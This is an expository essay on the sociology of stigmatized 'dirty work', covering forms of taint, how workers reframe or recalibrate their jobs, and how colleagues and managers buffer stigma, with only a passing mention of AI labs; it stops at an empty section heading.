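# How Workers in Morally Stigmatized Industries Justify Their Jobs, and Whether AI Labs Do the Same

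## What makes a job "dirty work"?

In sociology, "dirty work" means work that a substantial part of society regards as disgusting, degrading or immoral. Garbage collectors, embalmers, exotic dancers and bill collectors all do dirty work. People who make weapons, sell cigarettes or run casinos also face disapproval, but it is moral and involves little disgust. Whether people at frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models, face the same kind of disapproval is a newer question.

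Much of the research tries to explain why workers in despised occupations generally think well of themselves, even though people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. In *How can you do it?* (1999), the American management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner pointed out this pattern in earlier studies. They argued that stigma pushes workers to build a strong culture of their own, in which they learn to reframe, recalibrate or refocus the work (to change its meaning, the standard for judging it, or the part of it that gets attention) and to give less weight to what outsiders think.

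Workers can take pride in dirty work and still be under considerable strain. *Shouldering a silent burden* (Baran, Rogelberg and colleagues, 2012) compared workers who euthanized animals with those who did not, in a sample of 499 animal shelter workers. Those who did were under more strain, less satisfied and more reluctant to talk about their work with outsiders, but they were also more absorbed in the job.

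Workers do not always get their self-respect from their occupation. *Social Identity and Extreme Work* (2013) draws on interviews with 18 Haitian nursing assistants and 37 office janitors in American cities. The nursing assistants knew that others looked down on their job, but they and the janitors relied on church, family and the hope of something better, and regarded the work as temporary. The paper criticizes earlier theory for assuming that people chose their occupations fairly freely, which most of these immigrants had not. That assumption is probably safer for engineers and executives.

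### Where the idea comes from

The term "dirty work" goes back to the American sociologist Everett Hughes. In his 1951 essay "Work and the Self," he asked for concepts that would let sociologists compare the junk peddler and the professor without running down the professor or patronizing the peddler. He also held that every occupation contains dirty work of some kind, a claim that *Moral or Dirty Leadership* (Bouwmeester and Kok, 2018) takes as its starting point.

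His better-known essay, "Good People and Dirty Work" (Hughes, 1962), is much darker. It draws on conversations he had with respectable Germans about the Nazi mass murders during a long stay in West Germany in 1948. They were ashamed, and they said they had not known. Hughes thought cruel individuals could not fully explain the killings. He argued that the killers had something like an unspoken mandate from the rest of society, who could leave a wrong to others and avoid finding out much about it. He meant the argument to apply well beyond Germany. The journalist Eyal Press (2021) has since applied it to Americans whose jobs involve violence, including those who carry out lethal strikes with little public oversight. He writes that the public judges these workers harshly when it notices them at all, and overlooks its own part in the arrangement.

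Delegation also happens on a much smaller scale. Ashforth and Kreiner's *Contextualizing Dirty Work* describes Wen Shanshan, a doctoral student who grew up in a Chinese city where pupils cleaned their own classrooms and bathrooms, and nobody thought the task especially degrading. At university in Beijing, janitors did the cleaning. She felt some guilt at first, but gradually came to see it as somebody else's profession. Once a society makes an unwanted task a specialist's job, everyone else can distance themselves from both the task and the specialist.

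Later writers combined Hughes's idea with two others. In *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for any attribute that leads others to discredit a person. The term came from the Greeks, who cut or burned signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that dirt is matter out of place, so what counts as dirty depends on the order it disturbs.

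### Physical, social and moral taint

Researchers call the quality that makes a job dirty its "taint". Ashforth and Kreiner's 1999 article established the three forms of taint that nearly everyone in the field now uses.

Physical taint comes from contact with waste or death, as with garbage collectors and funeral directors, or from dangerous and noxious conditions. Social taint comes from regular contact with stigmatized people, as with prison guards, or from a servile position, as with shoe shiners. Moral taint comes from work that people consider sinful or dubious, such as exotic dancing, or that relies on deceptive, intrusive or confrontational methods, such as bill collecting.

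The boundaries between the types of taint are loose. Bouwmeester and Kok list correctional officers among the morally tainted occupations, while other writers use them as the standard example of social taint. Bickmeier (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Measure of the Experience of Dirty Work*, calls social taint perhaps the least defined of the three, because observers can easily confuse servility with low status. A single task can also taint a job. Management consulting is ordinarily a fairly clean occupation, but Baran and colleagues give the example of a consultant whose main assignment is to help companies dismiss their staff.

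A job's prestige is separate from its taint. Defense attorneys and lobbyists are tainted despite their high prestige, although that prestige may act as a status shield that softens the effect.

### Taint is a judgment, and judgments change

Taint varies with the setting, even when it comes from something physical like blood. Ashforth and Kreiner cite a 1960s hospital study in which the morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on. They suggest that people associated the blood on the attendant with death and the blood on the surgeons with rescue. Moral and social taint depend even more on local opinion because the threat they pose is symbolic. Nursing is considered noble, if messy, in many countries, but many people in Bangladesh have seen it as morally dirty because nurses work at night and touch men they don't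 know.

A job can be dirty work even if not everyone disapproves of it. Ashforth and Kreiner say that a "critical mass" of disapproving observers is enough to keep a stereotype alive, and Baran and colleagues say that workers feel the stigma once a moderately sized minority of the public disapproves. Workers may therefore have to defend a job that most people have no opinion about.

It therefore matters who the critics are. Bouwmeester and Kok object that most studies treat society as if it disapproved uniformly. They note that anti-tobacco campaigners work to stigmatize the tobacco industry, while healthy smokers mostly do not. Management consultants meet little objection from the clients who pay them but a good deal from those clients' employees. Any claim that an occupation is stigmatized is incomplete unless it identifies who holds the stigma and roughly how many of them there are.

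Moral stigma also changes over time. Actors were once stigmatized for feigning feelings for a living and stirring up troubling ones in the audience, moneylenders for charging interest, and retailers because people assumed they were unscrupulous. More recently, gambling has become more accepted; Ashforth and Kreiner cite Macau as an example. They connect such shifts with a general rise in liberal attitudes, which they say has also made people less tolerant of work that appears to violate the rights of humans or animals, such as child labor or the rough handling of livestock.

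Some occupations have deliberately worked to shed their stigma. Over the twentieth century, American cosmetic surgeons set up professional bodies that issued credentials, tied themselves to mainstream medicine and became respectable. Tattooists adopted hygiene rules and apprenticeships and renamed their parlors studios, but gained less respectability. Single events can also shift opinion quickly. The attacks of September 11, 2001 strengthened the heroic image of American firefighters, and the recession of 2007–09 helped to stigmatize investment bankers, though their daily work had changed much less than their reputation.

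### How much of the job, and how strongly

If every occupation includes some dirty work, as Hughes thought, the term risks covering every job. *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* (Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss, 2006) addresses this problem by distinguishing breadth from depth. Breadth is the proportion of the work that is dirty, or how central the dirt is to the occupation's identity. Depth is the intensity of the dirt and how directly the worker is involved in it. Classifying occupations as high or low on each dimension gives four categories.

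| | Large part of the work | Small part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong taint** | Embalmer | Animal-shelter worker who sometimes carries out euthanasia |
| **Mild taint** | Shoe shiner | University teacher |

The embalmer's stigma is "pervasive" because the public knows the occupation by its dirtiest task. The shelter worker's is "compartmentalized" because it comes from one grave task, while most people admire the rest of the work. The shoe shiner's stigma may be broad but mild, since shoe shiners spend the working day in a servile posture but few people recoil from it.

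How workers feel about a stigmatized job should depend on the kind of stigma it carries. *Social Identity and Extreme Work* summarizes the theory as saying that workers with a compartmentalized stigma tend to distance themselves from the occupation. Workers with a pervasive stigma are more likely to be torn, because they want to defend their work but have also absorbed society's low opinion of it.

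University teachers are a disputed case. *How do Clean Workers Cope with Dignity Violations and Idiosyncratic Stigma?* (2019) draws on a survey and 34 interviews with teaching-only staff at British business schools. The public respected their jobs, but the teachers felt that their own departments treated teaching as "rubbish work" for people who could not do research. Bickmeier reads the 2006 scheme differently and holds that a job with little taint of either sort is not dirty work. His reading seems more useful for classifying whole occupations, because the teachers resented their rank inside a respected profession, and if that were enough, it is hard to see which jobs would not count. The study still shows that stigma can come from colleagues as well as from the public.

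### Why moral taint may be different

*Dirty Work and Dirtier Work* (Ashforth and Kreiner, 2014) argued that moral taint differs from physical and social taint. For about fifteen years before that, most researchers had written as though all three worked in much the same way. People tend to see physical and social dirty work, such as burying the dead or looking after psychiatric patients, as more necessary than evil, which gives the workers what the paper calls a "necessity shield". They tend to see moral dirty work as more evil than necessary, so a casino dealer cannot count on the same protection.

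They also distinguished two grades of evil, as Bickmeier explains. Sometimes people object to an occupation's methods, as when a bill collector harasses debtors, and better methods would resolve the objection. In other cases, such as sex work, people object to the occupation's existence. Criticism of cigarette makers looks closer to the second case, since a tobacco company would still be selling cigarettes however well it behaved.

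Ashforth and Kreiner reason that an accusation of immorality threatens a worker's identity more gravely than an association with dirt. From this they derive four predictions about people in morally tainted work, compared with people in the other two kinds:

- They will have a stronger sense of being a separate group, an "us" facing a "them".
- They will rely more on fellow insiders for reassurance, because approval from outsiders is harder to get.
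- They will more often condemn the people who condemn them.
- They will depend more on defenses at the level of the organization, which fits industries whose routine business is itself the target (what researchers call core stigma).

Ashforth and Kreiner derived these theoretical propositions from earlier work and did not test them on new data, and the evidence that Bouwmeester and Kok collect is mixed. A study of sex-shop workers in London found that they turned to one another for support, as predicted. A study of retail bankers after the financial crisis did not report this. The bankers mostly blamed other groups and compared themselves with people who looked worse. Bouwmeester and Kok suggest that the bankers may not have needed one another's support because of their high status. *Stigma Hierarchies*, a six-year study of sex work in Canada, also shows that workers in a varied occupation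 can stigmatize one another, which makes them a less dependable source of support.

Bickmeier objects to the ranking. He argues that a soldier who kills enemy fighters abroad and a soldier who enforces martial law at home both do morally tainted work, but the public is likely to view the first as much less dirty. The particular value at stake may matter more than the category of taint. He adds that the 2014 argument makes almost no use of breadth and depth, and leaves out jobs with more than one taint.

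Comparing workers in the arms, tobacco and gambling industries can test some of this, because some of them can argue more convincingly than others that their work is necessary. A weapons engineer can point to national defense, while a cigarette marketer has no argument as strong. If the necessity shield works as Ashforth and Kreiner describe, the engineer should show the four reactions more weakly than the marketer.

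### Stigma and wrongdoing

Moral taint also differs from the other kinds because it involves blame. A critic who calls bankers greedy assumes that they could behave otherwise and, as Bouwmeester and Kok observe, wants them to, whereas nobody blames a garbage collector for the smell of garbage. On that view, the stigma is a demand for different conduct, which may be fair. Research that treats the stigma only as a source of stress for workers leaves this out. Blame also tends to rise with power. One scholar whom Bouwmeester and Kok cite expects people to judge a tobacco company's chief executive more severely than one of its blue-collar workers.

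Still, neither stigma nor its absence proves whether an occupation does harm. People once disapproved of actors, and in some places still disapprove of nurses, but this is poor evidence that either group harmed anyone. Child labor injured children in periods when most people accepted it, and the respectable Germans whom Hughes met had lived for years beside crimes that few of them had cared to ask about. To find out whether an occupation does harm, one has to examine its effects rather than rely on the public's opinion of the workers or the workers' opinion of themselves.

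## How do workers change the meaning of a stigmatized job?

In Ashforth and Kreiner's 1999 model, an outsider who calls an occupation dirty threatens the identity of everyone who partly defines themselves by it. Because the members face this threat together, they grow closer, and the culture of their occupation or work group grows stronger. That culture gives them beliefs about the work, comparisons with other jobs and attitudes toward critics, which they use to answer the stigma when a stranger brings it up or when they have doubts of their own.

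The model goes beyond the ordinary observation that people make excuses by including the role of culture. According to the model, a new prison guard learns a defense of the job from older colleagues, along with the rest of the trade, so he does not have to invent one. He also finds it easier to believe because everyone around him believes it.

Ashforth and Kreiner call the shared beliefs "ideologies". They use the word in a non-political sense, for ideas about what the job is and why it matters.

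### Reframing, recalibrating and refocusing

Reframing changes what the tainted part of the job means, and workers do it in two ways. They can infuse the work with value by tying it to something admirable. In Ashforth and Kreiner's later examples, pawnbrokers help people who are short of money, and housecleaners give parents more time with their families. Workers can also neutralize the bad side of the job without claiming that the job does any good. They may deny responsibility ("I don't make the rules"), deny injury ("nobody gets hurt") or deny the victim ("he brought it on himself"). The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described these denials in 1957 to explain how juvenile delinquents excuse their offenses, and Albert Bandura's later theory of moral disengagement includes closely related ones.

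*Coping with dirty work* (Soral, Pati and colleagues, 2022) reviews 39 studies of stigmatized workers. One of these studies, based on interviews with 12 Colombian paramilitary fighters, contains both forms of reframing. The fighters took pride in protecting civilians from guerrillas. They also distinguished between the men who carried out the violence and those who, like themselves, only facilitated it.

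Recalibrating means changing the standard used to judge the tainted part of a job. Workers admit that the bad thing exists but change how they measure its amount or severity. Some American midwives and British sex-shop workers in the review held that stigma is common and that their job is no different from any other.

Workers who refocus turn their attention to parts of the job that carry no stigma, without disputing the taint. British garbage collectors, for example, talked about working in the fresh air, and European domestic workers talked about flexible hours.

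Some of these tactics are easier to check than others. "Nobody gets hurt" is a factual claim that may be wrong. Recalibrating usually mixes a fact, such as how often something goes wrong, with a standard for what counts as often. When workers refocus, what they say is often true but doesn't answer the criticism. Good hours, for example, have no bearing on whether the work harms anyone.

### Deciding whose opinion counts

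In social weighting, workers condemn their critics as ignorant, hypocritical or malicious and give more weight to people who approve of the job. One nurse in a survey of aged-care workers thought that patients and colleagues valued the work very highly while outsiders made assumptions about it. Workers also choose comparisons that flatter them. Exotic dancers in one reviewed study looked down on nude dancing as dirtier than their own work, and Uber drivers in another thought they were better off than taxi drivers.

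Dempsey, Callaghan and Higgins (2024) point out in *Providers' experiences with abortion care* that social weighting and the ideologies support each other. People who are sure their work is valuable tend to think that critics have misunderstood it, which gives them less reason to doubt its value. Both beliefs attribute the stigma to outsiders. Colleagues can act as a social buffer against outsiders' views.

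Dempsey and colleagues reviewed 106 studies of abortion providers, with 4,250 participants in 28 countries. Providers met stigma in their communities and their workplaces, yet most were proud of the work and considered it important and necessary. Ashforth and Kreiner would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if people who already believe in abortion care were more likely to go into it.

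### One debt collector, every tactic

Imagine a debt collector who spends the day phoning people about overdue bills. The remarks below are invented illustrations and come from no study.

| Tactic | What the collector might say |
|---|---|
| Reframing: infusing value | "I help people get their finances back in order." |
| Reframing: denying responsibility | "The bank decides who gets a call. I just make it." |
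| Reframing: denying injury | "A phone call never hurt anybody." |
| Reframing: denying the victim | "They spent the money and promised to pay it back." |
| Recalibrating: how much | "I make eighty calls a day, and maybe two turn nasty." |
| Recalibrating: how bad | "In this business, raising your voice is pretty mild." |
| Refocusing | "The hours suit me, and I've become a good negotiator." |
| Social weighting: condemning critics | "People who sneer at us have never had a customer refuse to pay." |
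| Social weighting: favoring supporters | "The dentist we collect for sends us a card every Christmas." |
| Social weighting: flattering comparison | "At least I'm not a loan shark." |

Real collectors may favor only a few of these. The University of Queensland Business School has described research by Madeleine McKechnie, a doctoral student who spent 14 months inside a large debt-collection organization. Employees there mostly reframed their work by likening it to one of three more respectable occupations. Many saw themselves as detectives who traced people, looked into their finances and held them to account. Others saw themselves as salespeople who relied on persuasion, and a smaller but still sizable group saw themselves as financial counselors who taught people to manage their debts. McKechnie had expected collectors to justify the job by its benefits to society, for instance by arguing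 that the financial crisis would not have happened if more people had paid what they owed, but she heard little of this.

Defenses can also become part of office routine. Kiplinger's *Confessions of a Debt Collector*, a first-person account of working at a large agency, reports that collectors there logged job loss, illness or even the death of a spouse under a code that stood for "hard-luck story". The code makes it easy to deny the victim, because it labels every explanation an excuse before anyone has looked into it. But some debtors do lie. When one woman said that a thief had used her identity, the writer could not tell whether she was trying to avoid a legitimate bill. The industry's trade association attributed the many complaints about collectors to consumers' growing debts. This explanation discounts the critics, but it may be partly correct.

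### Telling the tactics apart

The simplest way to classify a remark is by how the worker handles the accusation. A worker who disputes what the tainted activity means, or whether it is bad at all, is reframing. One who accepts the accusation but plays it down is recalibrating, and one who changes the subject to something pleasant about the job is refocusing. A remark about the people who judge, or about workers who look worse, is social weighting.

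Many remarks combine two of these tactics. One of McKechnie's collectors said that he did not do debt collection, which to him meant "going to people's houses and repossessing things". He was giving his own job a new meaning and comparing himself with a rougher group. The garbage collectors who praised the fresh air were refocusing, but they were also comparing their job favorably with desk work. A careful researcher would record both tactics.

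Researchers also distinguish between the tactics differently. Dempsey and colleagues define refocusing as magnifying the features that recalibrating has already emphasized, which makes it a continuation of recalibrating. Researchers who surveyed aged-care workers put talk about the untainted side of the work into a single category, "recalibrating or refocusing." Counts of how often workers use each tactic are therefore hard to compare between studies.

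### Defense or belief?

It is hard to tell whether workers are managing the stigma of their job or just saying what they think. A debt collector who says that she helps people with their finances may be protecting her self-respect, describing what she has seen, or both.

Marks and Terry (2022), in *Examining 'dirty work' using an analysis of place and territorial stigma*, object that researchers tend to treat any justification as a response "to be discredited". They draw on 71 interviews with agents and managers of a British company that makes loans at customers' homes and collects repayments there every week. The industry argues that its loans keep poor households away from unregulated lenders and loan sharks. The comparison is flattering, but many of these households cannot borrow small sums from a bank. Whether the argument is right depends on what customers would do if the company closed,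 which cannot be determined from interviews with its staff.

How people use a statement is better evidence of whether it is a defense than its wording. If a collector calls herself a counselor in front of strangers but laughs at the idea with colleagues, she is probably using it as a defense. Researchers could also interview people before they take the job and again a year later to see whether the belief came first. Someone who simply believes that the calls do no harm should become less sure when shown good evidence that they do, while someone who needs the belief is more likely to keep it or move straight to a different defense.

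An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. Researchers could remind a random half of a workforce about the stigma, then ask everyone how much they agree with the same statement. If the reminder increased agreement, workers would evidently be using the statement to protect themselves, although it might still be true.

*Challenging aged care stigma through communication* (Manchha, Tann and colleagues, 2025), one of the few quantitative studies in this area, surveyed 184 aged-care workers, nearly all in Britain or the United States. The workers answered an open question about how society's view of aged care affected their own thoughts and feelings. They were not asked to defend the job, but about 52% did, for instance by calling the work essential or praising their colleagues' dedication. The other 48% repeated society's low opinion of the work or did not challenge it.

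Workers who defended the work had internalized less of the stigma, averaging 3.21 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.70 for the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also reported less psychological distress, but that difference was smaller, about a third of a standard deviation.

These figures don't show that defending a job protects the worker, because people who already feel well may find it easier to defend what they do. The question was also about society's perceptions, so some of those who repeated the low opinion may have been reporting it without sharing it.

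### What 39 studies found

Most of the other evidence is qualitative, and Soral and her colleagues reviewed much of it to find out what workers draw on when they cope with stigma. They searched seven databases for articles on dirty work that also mentioned coping, defense, meaning or similar terms, and found 668 records. After removing duplicates and applying their criteria, they kept 39 qualitative studies published between 2010 and 2021. They coded the results and discussion sections of each article and grouped the resources they found into six kinds.

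Some resources come from the job, such as a clear purpose, chances to learn, autonomy or good benefits. Others are lasting personal qualities, such as skill, experience and toughness. Workers also rely on support from colleagues, clients, unions and managers, and on humor and control over their emotions. The surrounding culture, including religion, and workers' confidence in their own abilities make these resources easier to use.

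Soral and her colleagues expect resources from the job and from stable personal qualities to bring lasting relief, because these resources change how people see the work. They expect a joke or a word of praise to help only for a while. Support from colleagues can also run out, as one study found among brothel workers, who comforted one another but competed for clients.

The review uses self-affirmation theory to explain why this works. According to the theory, people who feel their integrity is under threat can restore it by affirming another part of themselves, without dealing with the threat. For example, a street cleaner may take pride in supporting a family and feel better even though nobody's opinion of street cleaning has changed. If the theory is right, a worker's recovered self-respect doesn't show that he has answered the criticism, or even thought about it.

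Soral and her colleagues also propose that people in prestigious jobs rely on what the job offers, while people in low-prestige jobs rely on their own qualities. The support for this is weak. When they compared the two groups, "no clear distinction emerged". Only workers in high-prestige jobs used knowledge as a resource, by educating critics about the work. But the researchers count knowledge as a personal quality, so this finding goes against their proposal. Workers at every level of prestige appealed to the importance of their work.

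The review has other limits. Its propositions remain untested, and its samples range from a single funeral director to 199 janitors. The reviewers coded the original researchers' conclusions rather than the interviews, so the review repeats any tendency those researchers had to interpret too much as coping. The reviewers also excluded studies that described stigma but not how workers coped with it, so the review cannot show how often coping fails. None of the 39 studies focuses on people who make weapons or cigarettes, or who run casinos.

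### How well does the model hold up?

Ashforth and Kreiner built the theory in their 1999 paper from earlier ethnographies, without collecting new data. Ethnographers spend long periods observing a particular group of workers, so these studies probably overrepresent close-knit occupations. Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues later interviewed managers from 18 dirty-work occupations for *Normalizing dirty work* (2007), and the managers described using occupational ideologies along with other tactics. The interviews are good evidence that these ideologies exist in practice, but they do not show that stigma produced them.

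The claim that stigma leads to a strong culture looks like the weakest part of the model. Night shifts and physical danger can bind a group together even without outside disapproval. And Jensen and Sandström (2016), in *Dirty work as seriality*, found people in the arms and pornography industries who faced stigma without group support or a shared language for answering it. The immigrant janitors and nursing assistants in *Social Identity and Extreme Work* found support outside the occupation, in their communities and churches. Ashforth and Kreiner have since suggested that workers in individualist countries such as the United States are more likely to rely on private beliefs and defenses, though they say that research on such differences is very rare.

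The categories are also very flexible. A researcher can call it reframing if a worker praises the job, recalibrating if she admits a fault but calls it minor, and refocusing if she talks about her salary. A theory that can fit anything a worker says does not explain much. Manchha and her colleagues partly answer this objection by defining in advance what would count as a challenge to the stigma. Two coders working separately agreed closely on which answers qualified, and nearly half of the answers did not. Some cases were still awkward. One care worker said that people often asked whether she was mad to do such a badly paid job, and that this had no effect on her. The researchers thought her answer resembled refocusing, but they did not count it as a challenge because she said nothing good about the work.

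The tactics may also fail to reassure the workers who use them. The doorstep lenders' agents felt both tainted and valuable. Ashforth and Kreiner accept that flattering accounts of a job "often fall on deaf ears" among outsiders, and that workers in low-prestige jobs may come to wonder what is wrong with themselves. *The relationship between occupational stigma consciousness and occupational identity* (2026), a four-year study of trainee preschool teachers in China, notes that earlier research is divided on whether awareness of stigma weakens people's attachment to an occupation, strengthens it or makes no difference.

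Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss had offered a partial answer in *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* by adding system justification theory to the original model. According to this theory, people tend to accept the existing social order as fair, even when it ranks their own group near the bottom. This helps explain why workers whose jobs carry a pervasive stigma may feel torn about them. The revised model fits the evidence better, but it is also harder to refute because it now predicts both pride and shame.

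Workers' feelings about a job can also change over time. *Social Identity and Extreme Work* suggests that immigrant workers who accept a hard job as a step toward something better will grow ambivalent if the better life does not arrive, and that some will then decide the conditions are unjust and try to change them. The paper also covers 77 current and former activists at the janitors' union. Their work was not stigmatized in the same way, but 71 of them had infused it with great value, regarding it as a moral duty. Their loyalty to the organization was still conditional. When the union restructured to save money and weakened its janitors' representation, activists protested strongly, and all eight interviewees who had left said the union was failing the movement's goals.

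## How do colleagues and managers shield workers from stigma?

The colleagues who teach a prison guard to defend his job also protect him from people who disapprove of it. They are part of what researchers call a social buffer, the colleagues, friends and relatives who share or accept his view of the work. *Challenging the 'dirty worker'–'clean client' dichotomy* (Galazka and Wallace, 2023) quotes earlier research that calls this group an "inner circle of vetted people". Colleagues usually make up most of the circle. Managers influence who joins it, what newcomers see first and how they learn to deal with critics.

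### How a work group becomes a buffer

Danger is one reason colleagues grow close. A firefighter who enters a burning building depends on the rest of the crew, and afterwards they are the only people who know what it was like.

Rejection by outsiders can also push workers toward their colleagues. Ruiz Munoz (2020), in *The Influence of Socialization, Family and Sex on Newcomer Outcomes*, a dissertation on slaughterhouse recruits, collects examples from earlier studies. Students training as funeral directors tried to get a conversation going with a stranger before revealing their career, because revealing it usually ended the conversation. Bail bondsmen thought themselves respectable but kept apart from other people, who tended to reject them. People with such experiences have good reason to spend their evenings with colleagues, who will not ask how they can do the job. Shift work probably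 strengthens the habit, since colleagues may be the only people free at the same hours.

The group makes demands in return. Experienced ironworkers put newcomers through a ritual called "binging", which taught them what the crew expected and tested their self-control. Hospital security guards expected recruits to show enthusiasm for morbid and dangerous tasks, and recruits risked harassment if they did not. Recruits who want the group's protection may therefore have to act as though the work doesn't bother them, even if it does.

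### Firefighters and correctional officers

In *Sexuality, Masculinity, and Taint Management Among Firefighters and Correctional Officers*, Tracy and Scott (2006) compared firefighters, whose work is close-knit, with correctional officers, whose work is more solitary. Sarah Tracy spent 171 hours over 11 months studying officers at a women's prison and a county jail, and conducted 22 formal interviews. Clifton Scott spent two years visiting two city fire departments in the western United States, where he went out on calls, ate with the crews and interviewed 20 people. The projects were separate until halfway through the second, when Tracy and Scott noticed that the two groups used similar tactics with very different success and started comparing their material.

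The two jobs are more alike than their reputations suggest. Both bring workers into contact with bodily fluids and with people much of the public looks down on. Fewer than 10% of the emergency calls to the fire departments were about a fire, and most of those fires were trivial, such as a smoking light fixture. The crews spent far more of their time on medical calls.

Yet the firefighters hardly talked about medical work. One told Scott that they would discuss a long, complicated medical call for a minute and a burning dumpster for an hour and a half. They cooked and ate together at the station and had plenty of time for stories, so they kept confirming one another's picture of themselves as people who run into burning buildings. Outsiders confirmed it too. After a false alarm, one crew had what the driver called a tradition of driving the truck through a district of bars and restaurants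 and ringing the bell while people waved.

Correctional officers, who worked mainly alone among inmates and visitors, had much less of this protection. One boasted of being an "asshole every day", and another smiled when someone introduced him as the most hated officer. Insults like these can earn a man respect on a factory floor, where workmates can laugh along. An officer alone with inmates had nobody to admire his toughness, and the boast also implied that he was a bad person. Officers said the police looked down on them, and one complained that doctors and nurses frowned when officers brought in women in handcuffs and chains. Many blamed the inmates or thought about their salary and pension instead.

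The comparison cannot show whether the firefighters were happier because they had one another, since the two occupations also differed in other ways. In a 1994 occupational survey, firefighters scored 53 for prestige and correctional officers 40, on a scale from 19 to 76. Tracy and Scott put most weight on gender. Firefighters could describe their work as masculine heroism, while officers spent much of the day on tasks such as handing out toilet paper, which made them feel like maids or babysitters.

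Officers are also less isolated than this account suggests. Chenault and Collins (2019) found in ethnographic data that new correctional officers learn to handle stigma mainly through stories, and that officers mostly manage it by reframing their work. Tracy heard something similar at a briefing before a shift. An inmate had overdosed on a drug he had made in his cell, and an officer remarked that the inmate would probably have died at home, with no one to care for him. Even people who work alone can pick up a shared defense of the job at moments like this.

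A weak buffer against stigma may harm workers. In a 2007 chapter, *Dirty Work and Discipline Behind Bars*, Tracy and Scott link much of the burnout and turnover among correctional officers to the difficulty of thinking well of themselves in the job. That is plausible, although danger and stress could explain much of both. In *The Construction of Correctional Officers*, Tracy (2004) described how prison and jail routines encouraged officers to become withdrawn and detached, and to think in terms of "us" and "them". Officers can evidently feel cut off from other people without getting much comfort from one another.

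### Gallows humor and jargon

People who work with death and injury often joke about them in ways that outsiders would find shocking. In *Cracking Jokes and Crafting Selves*, Tracy, Myers and Scott (2006) studied how correctional officers, firefighters and emergency call-takers use humor to make sense of their work and manage their identities. A grim joke lets a worker mention something horrible without saying how he feels about it. If his colleagues laugh, he learns that they noticed it too and find it bearable. The joke also shows who belongs to the group, because he would not tell it to a stranger.

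Jargon works in a similar way. The firefighters Scott observed used "bullshit callers" for people who seemed to have no good reason to phone, and had a cruder word for homeless people who had soiled themselves. Such labels save time, but they also express a judgment, which recruits are likely to adopt along with the word.

Scott saw what this can lead to when he went with one crew to two calls within about an hour. The first caller, a man at a bus station, had a swollen hand and said he was short of breath. On the way, the firefighters joked that he would have scabies and therefore be a crystal meth addict. The man, who appeared to be homeless, told them spiders were coming out of his hands. They shouted at him, refused to take him to the hospital, bandaged his wound and suggested he walk to a clinic. The second caller, a woman in her sixties who felt dizzy, lived in a luxury apartment with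 an ocean view. The crew examined her politely, spent at least five minutes explaining her options and offered her a ride to the hospital, which she declined.

Tracy and Scott judged that neither caller was seriously ill. Two calls are not much evidence, and the crew may have had bad experiences with earlier patients at the bus station. But the crew had decided what sort of person the man was before they met him.

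Humor can draw attention to unpleasant work instead of making it feel normal. The management consultants interviewed for *Accentuating dirty work* used jokes to highlight the stress of their jobs, some to criticize conditions in their firms and others to show clients and managers how much they could take. Researchers who treat every dark joke as a way of coping will therefore miss some complaints.

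### What a buffer keeps out

Workers who spend most of their time with colleagues hear less criticism, and they often hear it second-hand. Colleagues retell an outsider's objection as a story about someone who did not understand the job, and their listeners have the same reasons to reject it. Anyone who half agrees with the critic risks losing the group's support by saying so. If doubters tend to leave or keep quiet, the remaining workers' agreement that the work is harmless is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may be repeating one another's opinions.

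The people directly affected by the work could often tell staff the most about it, but they may also be the easiest to ignore. Tracy occasionally saw officers pretend not to hear inmates' requests, or close the window through which inmates could speak to them. She and Scott warn that blaming clients can make workers feel better while harming the clients, and that in an emergency service it could lead to someone's death. They add that a group that celebrates danger may take unnecessary risks, and that the sexual banter that bonded the firefighters can make it harder for women to join.

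Loyalty may also make it harder for organizations to hear criticism. In *The Role of Identification in Giving Sense to Unethical Organizational Behavior*, Ploeger and Bisel ran an experiment on how members talk about their organization's wrongdoing. The results suggest that people who identify strongly with an organization are more inclined to defend what it did, which may make it harder for the organization to learn from the wrongdoing.

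Avoiding critics is not always a loss, though. A nurse at an abortion clinic who walks past the protesters outside has probably heard their argument already. Contact with outsiders can also be positive. Galazka and Wallace argue that researchers assume too readily that clients keep their distance from dirty workers, when some clients are warm towards them. In Tracy and Scott's view, the woman in the apartment gave the firefighters a welcome chance to show their expertise.

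### What managers say they do

Managers share the stigma of their occupation and also have to keep other people willing to do the work. Ashforth and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 occupations for *Normalizing dirty work*, and the managers described two main strains, the complexity of their roles and their strong awareness of the stigma. According to HR Salon's *Somebody Has to Do It*, a summary of the study for personnel managers, 39 of the 54 interviewees said society misunderstood their occupation.

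The researchers sorted the managers' methods of countering taint into four families. The first, occupational ideologies, consists of the reframing, recalibrating and refocusing that workers also use. A manager of animal control officers told them all to find something in the job that made them feel good, such as placing a dog with a child, because there were "a lot of bad aspects". Other managers might remind staff of the job's conveniences. Another summary of the study for practitioners, by Management Resources, gives the example of used-car salesmen who work only six hours a day.

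Managers also relied on social buffers. Embalmers, for instance, can go to meetings of morticians' associations, where nobody finds their occupation strange. Some buffers seem to depend on looking down on someone else. HR Salon's summary counts high-class call girls who despise streetwalkers as an example of social buffering, although their remarks are clearly social weighting.

A third set of methods involves confronting clients and the public. A chauffeur may refuse to let a client treat him as a servant. A lawyer may joke about ambulance chasers before anyone else does, and a car salesman may take extra care to be honest with customers. The salesman's approach seems the most likely to answer critics, because it changes the conduct they object to.

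Defensive tactics make the stigma easier to live with and leave other people's opinions alone. The summary's example is a janitor who likes working at night because the people who use the building have gone home. Tracy and Scott and Ruiz Munoz report other tactics that serve the same purpose, some from their own research and some from earlier studies:

- Scientists who experiment on live animals avoid telling new acquaintances the details of their work.
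- Care workers who bathe clients wear gloves, which put a symbolic as well as a physical barrier between them.
- Exotic dancers tell themselves that they are only playing a role.
- Correctional officers remind themselves that inmates had to "work really hard" to get into prison.
- Officers and firefighters blame "the system" and say that they just work there.
- Male officers make jokes at their own expense, which let them feel tough.

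Ashforth and his colleagues think that when a whole group uses the same tactics, its managers may be largely responsible. Managers train newcomers, provide role models and teach staff how to deal with outsiders' attitudes. This may be true, but the researchers heard it from managers, who are likely to notice their own influence more than the influence workers have on each other.

### Bringing in a recruit

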